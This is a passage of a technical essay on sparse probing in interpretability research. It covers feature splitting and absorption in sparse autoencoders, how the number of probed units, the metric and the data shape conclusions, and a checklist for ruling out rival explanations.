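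### The letters L and N

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a token, a feature with undisputed labels. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. They used the SAE latents as coordinates because the residual stream has no privileged basis in principle. For each letter, they trained a dense linear probe and k-sparse probes on the latents, with k from 1 to 15. They ranked the latents by their weights in a probe with an L1 penalty.

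In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, the F1 for the letter L rose sharply from k=1 to k=2, while the curve for N stayed roughly flat. The SAE had two latents for L, one for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and one for tokens starting with capital "L". The label was a union of these two cases, like "athlete", so the probe needed both latents to cover it.

Researchers call this feature splitting, and it resembles the splitting of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues suspect in larger models. Chanin and colleagues don't consider it much of a problem, since both latents are easy to find and someone might prefer them separate. To count splits automatically, they recorded one whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. They picked this threshold after inspecting cases like the letter L, where splitting raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. By this count, SAEs with a lower L0 split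 letters more often.

### Absorption

The same researchers found a worse problem in an SAE on layer 3. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead.

The "short" latent points only slightly in the direction of the dense probe for S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main latent usually is on an S word, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent usually does. Zeroing it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, zeroing it had no significant effect. The "short" latent evidently signalled S for this word in place of the main latent. Chanin and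 colleagues call this absorption.

The pressure towards sparsity explains this. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE could fire both latents whenever the word appears. If their directions are perpendicular unit vectors and each feature has strength 1, the total activation is 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, which reduces both the L1 penalty and the number of active latents.

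Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy experiment by training an SAE with four latents on four features at right angles to each other, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one of the rare features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rare feature's latent combined both features' directions.

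The common feature's latent fires on 20 of every 25 positive examples and on no negatives, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. Adding the absorbing latent raises F1 to 1. This gain of 0.11 is well above the rule's threshold of 0.03, so the absorption would count as a split.

Absorption by many specific latents would instead produce a nearly flat curve, as if the feature had a dedicated latent. If the first latent has a recall of 0.8 and perfect precision, another latent has to find a further 5% of the positives to raise F1 by 0.03, which a latent for a single word will rarely do. The curve would stay below the dense probe's score because the first latent misses so many positives.

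Chanin and colleagues therefore measured absorption directly. They took tokens that the dense probe classified correctly but on which none of the latents they had counted for that letter fired, then estimated the effect of removing each active latent. They counted a case as absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. This method probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where several latents contribute or the main latent fires weakly. It also doesn't work after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

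Every SAE tested showed some absorption. It was more common in wider SAEs (those with more latents) and in SAEs with a lower L0. This makes sense because a wider SAE has more room for latents as specific as "short", and a lower L0 puts more pressure on the SAE to fire one latent instead of two when one is enough.

L0 also affects the kind of mistake the best single latent makes. With a low L0, the latent tends to have high precision and low recall, and with a high L0 the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE matched the dense probe.

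The absorbed feature may not be exactly the first-letter feature the researchers were looking for. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) revisited the first-letter task in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using 36 SAEs for the same model. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of that letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. Most were broader, and the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a "b" near the start.

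In one of these SAEs, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S. Another latent, for the fragment "st", fired on 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that absorption can be an overlap between two categories the SAE has learned, rather than a specific category taking over part of a general one. They also found absorption spread over latents for words and stems, which each accounted for about 1% of the main latent's misses and together accounted for 50% to 71%. Any one of these latents would raise F1 by much less than 0.03.

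### Other causes of a gain of 0.03

A second latent can also improve the probe without splitting or absorption. Suppose two latents respond to every L token, each with d′ = 2, and their errors are independent. On a balanced test set, F1 would rise from 0.84 with one latent to 0.92 with two, because the probe averages out some of the noise.

The second latent may also remove false positives. If the main latent fires on every token that starts with L but also on some whose second letter is L, its precision might be 0.8 and its F1 0.89. A second latent that fires only on those false positives could raise F1 to 1 if the probe gives it a negative weight, even though it never fires on a token that starts with L. Zhang and colleagues' finding about "b" makes this quite plausible.

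Chance matters most for rare letters. Suppose a test set has 60 tokens for a letter and the probe finds 48 of them with no false positives. Finding three more raises F1 by 0.03. With 26 letters and 14 steps from k=1 to k=15, each SAE has 364 steps where F1 could rise by chance.

The rule can also miss real splits. If two latents divide a letter's tokens between them without error, and the smaller one covers a share s of the tokens, adding it raises F1 by s/(2 − s). This gain exceeds the 0.03 threshold only if s is above about 6%. The gains of 0.05 to 0.1 that guided the choice of threshold would correspond to shares of roughly 10% to 18%.

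*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much scores vary by chance in similar tests. It repeatedly scored a single SAE with different random seeds on SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. In the default sparse-probing test, two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 at k=1, and by 0.012 at k=5, for the difference to be reliable. These thresholds don't apply directly to the first-letter rule, because they are based on average accuracies on five other datasets, while the rule compares neighbouring values of k on the same tokens. Still, a gain of 0.03 seems small enough to be worth retesting on a fresh sample.

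The co-activation test for unions would distinguish most of these cases, since the latents fire on different positive examples after a split and on the same ones with averaging. With false-positive removal, the second weight is negative. Absorption is harder to tell from a split, because the latents fire on different examples in both cases. The best clue to absorption is that the absorbing latent has some other obvious meaning, such as the word "short".

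The threshold matters more now that researchers use first-letter scores to compare SAE designs. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) introduced an SAE in which a latent can fire only if its assigned parent does. They report that it does about as well on splitting and absorption as the Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct activations at several levels of detail, and that both do better than a TopK SAE. In Chanin and colleagues' original procedure, the threshold affects both scores. Lowering it would count more latents as splits, which would leave fewer tokens on which none of them fires and so less measured absorption.

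### Results on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides curves for more ordinary labels than first letters. It uses 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a tweet is happy or whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers probed Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, using the latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes.

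Average AUC rose with k and with the SAE's L0, while the number of latents in the SAE made little difference. The researchers chose k=16 for probes that a person could inspect and k=128 for performance. If most of these labels had a dedicated latent, they would have had little reason to use k=128.

Even the larger probes did worse on average than dense ones. To test whether SAE probes were still useful, the researchers tried several methods on each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. That was an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The results were similar with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. An SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so its latents may have lost some of the information.

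Some of the best single latents were misleading. One had an AUC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human text, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Another had an AUC of 0.99 for the phrase "living room", but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

More latents can make that second kind of problem worse. For the "living room" task and one other, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance. On test data that differed from the training data, the top-ranked latent alone had an AUC 0.024 and 0.052 higher than all eight together. Adding latents may therefore raise AUC on data like the training data but lower it on data that differs.

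Part of the rise can also come from mistakes in the labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote of three language models differed from the original label on a quarter of the sentences. The researchers trained several probes on the original labels and tested them against the vote. On the sentences where the two differed, a probe on a single latent was the most accurate, a probe on 128 latents came second and a dense probe was the least accurate. The larger probes had evidently learned more of the labelling errors, which would have raised their scores on the original labels.

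### Neurons against transcoder latents

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski probed neurons and transcoder latents on these same 113 tasks. They describe the neurons as sparsified, meaning that only the largest activations in a layer are used, but their results table labels them as dense.

At k=1, neurons matched or beat the latents of all eight transcoders, with average AUC leads of 0.011 to 0.071. A fuller set of results, which uses the best layer for each task, also covers larger k. The table shows four of the nine model-transcoder pairs.

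| Model | Neurons, k=1 | Latents, k=1 | Neurons, k=16 | Latents, k=16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons outperformed transcoder latents in all nine pairs at every k compared, but the gap narrowed from 0.028–0.070 at k=1 to 0.012–0.031 at k=16, so the latents have steeper curves. If a gradual rise indicated superposition, transcoder latents would have more of it than neurons, even though transcoders are designed to undo superposition.

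A better explanation seems to be that the labels are broader than the latents. A dictionary with a hundred thousand latents or more tends to learn specific features, so a probe for a broad label such as "happy tweet" has to add several latents together. The exceptions support this explanation. Transcoders consistently beat neurons only on the tasks from Gurnee and colleagues that involve detecting a particular two-word phrase, where the label is likely to be as narrow as a latent.

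### Benchmarks at one, two or five latents

Most papers on new SAE designs report probe scores at only one or a few values of k. *Beyond SAEs* uses k=1 and k=5 to compare seven methods, including its own, ConSDL, which finds the latents for each input by optimisation instead of with an encoder. For the image model CLIP, the score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six datasets. For the language model Pythia 160M, it is the average AUC on the 113 tasks.

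| Method | CLIP, k=1 | CLIP, k=5 | Pythia, k=1 | Pythia, k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| TopK SAE | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| iSAE | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

On CLIP, ConSDL is best at k=1 and the matching pursuit SAE is best at k=5. The iSAE is far behind at k=1 but overtakes the Matryoshka SAE at k=5. Reporting only k=1 would make the iSAE look nearly useless for images, although four more latents bring it close to the others. On Pythia, the ranking changes less, and the matching pursuit SAE is last at both values of k.

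ConSDL's small gain on CLIP, from 0.52 to 0.55, is a little surprising, because ConSDL tends to learn finer latents than other methods, and a probe for a broad class might gain a lot from combining several. Where a ReLU SAE had a single latent for beer bottles, ConSDL had five, for things like bottle necks and bubbles. But these five often fired on the same images, so each could add less than the upper-case L latent adds to the lower-case one.

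A comparison between SAEs can also lead to the same conclusion at every k. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained an SAE to preserve what linear probes can read from a layer and compared it with a standard SAE at k=1, 2 and 5. The new SAE showed no gain at any k. At k=5 its average AUC was 0.004 lower (95% interval 0.001 to 0.007). Each SAE was trained only once, so this small deficit may not be typical of the method.

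Some changes in ranking between values of k are probably noise. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of levels. In SAEBench's default test, the rankings at k=1 and k=10 had a correlation of −0.4. If each ranking covers just the four versions, 9 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation this low or lower, so it would happen by chance more than a third of the time. At k=1, a different version also scored best with each of the three training seeds.

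The 113-task version of the test was much steadier. When Chanin rescored the same SAE, the smallest reliable difference was 0.004 at k=1 and 0.008 at k=5, but these figures account only for scoring noise. Even with this test, the four versions were hard to separate after retraining, and at k=16 the best version again varied across the three seeds.

### Requiring every latent to fire

A linear probe adds latents together, so it can represent a union by firing when any one of them is active. Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter rule with no weights to fit. They ranked latents by their individual F1 for a class, took the top N, and predicted the class only when all N were active.

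Their explanation is that each latent in an SAE with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can isolate a class only if one such boundary separates it from everything else. A class surrounded by others needs several boundaries, each excluding some of its neighbours. In a two-dimensional example of this kind, F1 rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven.

Zhang and colleagues also tested image embeddings from ten ImageNet classes and text embeddings of Yelp reviews. For tench, a kind of fish, five latents raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star reviews, three latents raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590. As latents were added, F1 typically fell from the start in SAEs with a low L0, rose and then fell at intermediate values, and rose slowly when L0 was high.

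A short calculation gives all three shapes. Suppose each latent fires on a fraction r of the examples in the class and a fraction q of the others, independently of the other latents. Predicting the class only when all N latents fire then gives a recall of rᴺ and a false-alarm rate of qᴺ. The table shows F1 when the class makes up 10% of the examples.

| Latents | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 | N=5 | N=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
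| Low L0 (r = 0.60, q = 0.01) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Intermediate L0 (r = 0.95, q = 0.30) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| High L0 (r = 0.99, q = 0.70) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Each added latent removes some false positives, but also any class members on which it doesn't fire. Very selective latents leave few false positives to remove, so the lost recall outweighs the gain in precision. When latents fire on almost everything, each one removes few class members, and many of them together can pick out the class.

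No token starts with both a lowercase and a capital L, so requiring both latents for that letter would bring recall and F1 to zero, whereas a linear probe's curve jumps at k=2 with the same two latents. A fall in the intersection's curve at N=2 therefore doesn't show that one latent was enough, because the second may cover a different part of the class.

The results also depended on the type of SAE. Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 image and review classes scored best with several latents. But when Zhang and colleagues included TopK SAEs, 12 of the 15 had their best overall score with a single TopK latent. Even a probe that reads one TopK latent depends on all the others, because a latent in a TopK SAE fires only if it is among the most active. Other latents can therefore keep it from firing on inputs that would otherwise be false positives.

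## How the choice of k, metric and data can create or hide a dedicated neuron

The table compares nine of the results described so far. The object classes come from Agrawal and colleagues, the image outlines from Fong and Vedaldi, the grammatical attributes from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, the supertags from Durrani and colleagues, the first letters from Chanin and colleagues, the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, and the three Pythia results from Gurnee and colleagues.

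| Feature | Units | Metric | Score at k=1 | Where the curve flattens | Researchers' conclusion | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 object classes | AlexNet conv-5 filters | Average precision | Under half the full score for most classes | 90% of the full score at 40 filters (median) | Mostly distributed | Each class is a union of narrower visual types |
| Concepts outlined in images | AlexNet conv-5 filters | Overlap of areas | Beats the whole layer for 24% of concepts | Peaks at 8 to 128 filters, depending on the category | Most concepts need several filters | A few filters can't cover enough of the image |
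| Grammatical attributes | BERT output dimensions | Normalised mutual information | About 0.15 at k=2 | About 35 | More dispersed than in fastText | Arbitrary axes; a probe that fits badly at larger k |
| CCG supertags | Output dimensions of all BERT layers | Accuracy | Not tested | 698 or 1,500, depending on the tolerance | Syntax is spread over many neurons | There are 1,272 labels to tell apart |
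| Two-word phrases | Pythia neurons | F1 | Almost perfect | k=1 | Superposition | Small groups of features at right angles, each mixed over a few neurons |
| French text | Pythia neurons | F1 | Almost perfect | k=1 | Apparently dedicated | Rare triggers missing from the test set |
| False statements | Pythia neurons | Accuracy | Poor | About 1,024, at 90% | A response to unexpected endings | Different neurons for different kinds of fact |
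| First letter L | SAE latents | F1 | Well below the score at k=2 | k=2 | One latent for "l" and one for "L" | Little doubt here, since the two latents fire on different tokens |
| 113 mixed tasks | SAE latents | AUC | 0.64 to 1.00 in a selection of tasks | Nearly all tasks keep improving with k | Worse than dense probes on average | Labels broader than single latents |

These results use six different metrics and several kinds of unit, so the points where the curves flatten aren't comparable. Two-word phrases and French text have almost the same curve, yet Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the phrases share neurons and that French has its own neurons. They could tell the two cases apart only by recording the neurons' activity on other text.

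### Reporting one value of k

A researcher who tests only k=1 can't know how much accuracy additional neurons would add. In the bell-curve model, an accuracy of 0.80 at k=1 might be the most the layer can reach, or it might come from one of ten equal, independent neurons that together reach 0.996.

Starting at a large k can hide a dedicated neuron. Durrani and colleagues, for example, increased k in steps of about 100 BERT dimensions. If a single dimension picked out every determiner perfectly, their curve would look much the same as if it took ten dimensions together to do so.

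Some researchers borrow a value of k from earlier work. Mikriukov and colleagues limited their sparse probes to 16 filters because Fong and Vedaldi had found 16 to be best for objects. But that was an average for one category, on one task, in one layer of AlexNet. There is little reason to expect 16 to be best in the newer networks they probed.

The choice of k can also affect which method of ranking neurons looks best. Antverg and Belinkov tested a linear probe with two rankings, one from its own weights and one from the greedy search with a Gaussian probe. They found that the greedy ranking gave higher accuracy for small sets, while the probe's own ranking did better for large ones. They suggest this is partly because a greedy search tries every dimension individually but only a shrinking fraction of the possible sets as set size grows.

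### How close to the ceiling is close enough?

Researchers often summarise a curve by the number of neurons needed to get close to the full score. This number depends heavily on the definition of "close". The table applies eight definitions to the earlier example, which has sixteen independent neurons with d′ = 1 each and a ceiling of 0.977.

| Rule | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| Half of the full accuracy | 0 |
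| Half of the gain over guessing | 2 |
| 90% of the full accuracy | 6 |
| Within five points of the ceiling | 9 |
| Within two points | 12 |
| Within one point | 14 |
| Within half a point | 15 |
| 95% of the full d′² | 16 |

The top row is zero because guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5. For identical layers, a paper that used the 90% rule could report 6 neurons, while one that used the half-point rule could report 15.

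Small errors in the scores matter too, because the accuracy curve is nearly flat where these rules apply. For BERT's supertags, the 698 dimensions that Durrani and colleagues chose under their two-point rule scored 91.73% on the test set, and all the dimensions together scored 92.16%. The gap is 0.43 points, so the 698 dimensions would also have met the half-point rule, for which the researchers reported needing 1,500. Presumably they chose the sets using other data, where the gap was larger. The extra 802 dimensions raised test accuracy by only 0.63 points, so an error of a tenth of a point could shift the count by more than 100.

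The ceiling also depends on what the dense probe can read. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAE probes that read only the last token beat dense probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, they beat the last-token dense probes on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added dense probes that could draw on every token, so much of the gain came from reading more text.

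### Accuracy, AUC and log loss

As with two-word phrases, log loss can keep falling long after accuracy has levelled off. The table shows the best possible scores on balanced data for a hypothetical layer with at least 64 independent neurons, each with d′ = 1.

| Neurons (k) | Accuracy | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.193 |
| 16 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.060 |
| 32 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.0066 |
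| 64 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00009 |

Going from 32 neurons to 64 raises accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points but cuts log loss by a factor of about 70. On a test set of 1,000 examples, the accuracy gain would mean about two fewer mistakes, which is easy to miss.

In this model, AUC flattens even earlier than accuracy does, at half the k for the same neurons. AUC with k neurons is Φ(√(k/2)), which is exactly the accuracy with 2k neurons.

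Accuracy and AUC can make a widely distributed code look compact. A probe might reach 99% accuracy with a handful of neurons even when dozens of others carry an equally strong signal.

Log loss can mislead too, as it did with the Gaussian probes for grammar and perhaps with the kink for two-word phrases. Plotting accuracy and log loss together makes it easier to notice when either one is misleading.

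### Choosing the best neuron by luck

The best of thousands of neurons will score above chance even if none of them carries information about the feature. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 such neurons, each on 200 balanced examples. Their accuracies average 0.50, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035. The highest is typically almost four standard deviations above the average, or about 0.64, but the same neuron would score 0.50 on average on new examples.

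Chance can also make a feature look distributed when none of the neurons carries any signal. If the researcher takes the ten neurons with the largest mean differences on those 200 examples and sums their activations, the probe will score about 0.79 on the same examples, and the score will rise steadily with k.

The remedy is to choose neurons on some examples and score them on others. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues picked dimensions on a validation set and reported scores on a test set. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best filter on their training images and scored it on separate ones. They point out that Network Dissection, the earlier method they built on, didn't use separate images for choosing and scoring.

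Choosing a layer by its test score causes a similar but smaller bias. Suppose probes on 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 0.80, and each is tested on 200 new examples. If their errors were independent, the best probe would score about 0.86. Probes on neighbouring layers share many errors, so the real bias is probably smaller. Gurnee and colleagues chose layers this way, which may have raised their averages slightly.

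Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem, since they used test scores when choosing their values of k and their SAEs. They relied on trends across many datasets, which are less likely to be due to chance. They also used validation scores to choose between probing methods, which avoids the more serious problem of picking the best of many SAE probes by test score and making SAEs look better than they are.

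### Averages that match no feature

An average curve can have a shape that none of the individual curves has. Suppose a study covers ten features. Accuracy for one of them jumps from 0.5 to 1 at k=1, for another at k=2, and so on up to k=10. No feature improves gradually, and one can be classified perfectly from a single neuron. But the average rises in a straight line, by 0.05 with each added neuron, as if every feature were spread evenly over ten neurons.

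Real data contain mixtures like this. When Kantamneni and colleagues plotted all 113 tasks separately, most curves rose fairly smoothly, but some jumped at a particular k. The average of all the curves shows only a gradual rise.

Averages can also hide exceptions. For instance, fastText's large lead over BERT at two dimensions was an average over 36 languages, but BERT was already ahead in the Indic languages.

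Another kind of average curve combines several layers. If a researcher picks the best layer separately for each k, the score at k=1 may come from layer 5 and the score at k=8 from layer 12. The increase between those scores is then weak evidence of how either layer stores the feature.

It is better to show each feature's curve for a fixed layer, or at least to report how many features come close to their own ceiling at k=1.

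### Labels that come with shortcuts

The choice of negative examples can make a broad neuron look dedicated. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron for anything political could look like a politician neuron. If the negatives are random words instead, a neuron for people in general could look like one, because few random words are names of people who aren't politicians.

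Suppose a neuron responds equally to every person's name and to nothing else. Its AUC for politicians would be close to 1 if the negatives were random words, but would drop to 0.75 if half of them were names of other people. Gurnee and colleagues used such a mixture for some of their LaTeX features. When probing for denominators, for instance, they took half of the negatives from numerators and half from random tokens.

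Positive and negative examples can also differ in ways unrelated to the label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.988 to 0.991 for each of three different topics in a collection of news articles. The same latent had an AUC of 1.000 on a task about whether a text was short, and they concluded that it was responding to length. If they had tested only one topic, the latent would have looked like a strong candidate for one dedicated to that topic.

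Allowing the probe more neurons wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the curve was already near its maximum at k=1. A simple check is to train a classifier on the text's length alone and see how well it predicts the label.

### Random labels

A probe can also do well by memorising. The random-label test that Antverg and Belinkov used on grammar probes comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They call the task with random labels a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This measure describes the probe and is different from the selectivity of a neuron.

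On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it gained almost nothing on the real task while memorising far more. This memorisation is a drawback of using a nonlinear probe as the ceiling, even though it might detect codes that a linear one would miss.

Memorisation also depends on k. With all 9,984 BERT dimensions, Durrani and colleagues' probe scored 96.0% on parts of speech and 81.6% on random labels. With the best 400, it scored 95.9% and 64.2%. The other 9,584 dimensions added almost nothing to accuracy on the real task but made it much easier for the probe to memorise words. If accuracy keeps rising slowly at large k, some of the rise may be due to memorisation.

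Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity, the gap between real-task and control-task accuracy, as a way to interpret probe accuracy. But the size of this gap is hard to interpret because control accuracy depends on the model's representations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the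 trained model with a random one.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a lookup table can solve the control task without learning any weights. The table returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. If 5% of the test words are new and 80% of those have a different label from the one guessed, it scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.80 = 96%. A task this artificial may be a poor guide to how a probe behaves on real grammar.

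A researcher who searches over neurons can also shuffle the labels across examples and rerun everything, including the choice of neurons and layer. Any score above chance then comes from the search. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's test, in which a word keeps its random label from training to testing, so memorised labels still help on the test set. The two tests detect different errors, and both take little compute.

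### A procedure

A researcher can rule out most of the rival explanations with the following steps.

1. **Separate the data.** Use one set of examples to choose neurons and fit probes, another to choose the layer and settings, and a third for the final scores. This rules out a neuron that won by luck.
2. **Plot every feature separately.** Start at k=1 and keep raising k until the score levels off, recording both accuracy and log loss. This prevents an average, a single value of k or a saturated metric from determining the shape of the curve.
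3. **Add the dense probe's score.** The dense probe should read the same layer and tokens as the sparse one. A sparse curve that levels off well below it hasn't captured all the information available to a linear classifier.
4. **Add two random baselines.** If k random neurons do nearly as well as the chosen ones, the information is widespread. If the best k coordinates do equally well after a random rotation, the shape of the curve has little to do with neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used a related baseline, a probe on k random directions.
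5. **Repeat the search with random labels.** Shuffling labels across examples exposes errors in the search, and random labels for each word show how much the probe can memorise.
6. **Make the negatives harder, then make them natural.** Near misses rule out neurons that respond to only part of the feature or to something broader. Text in natural proportions reveals false alarms that a balanced dataset hides. Very rare triggers can still escape, so it is also worth reading the strongest activations on text that shouldn't contain the feature.
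7. **Delete the best neuron and search again.** This rules out redundant copies. Repeating it until the score falls to that of random neurons gives a rough count of them.
8. **Check which neurons fire together.** This test, described earlier for athletes, rules out a union of simpler features. To rule out an intersection as well, use examples that differ from the target in only one part.
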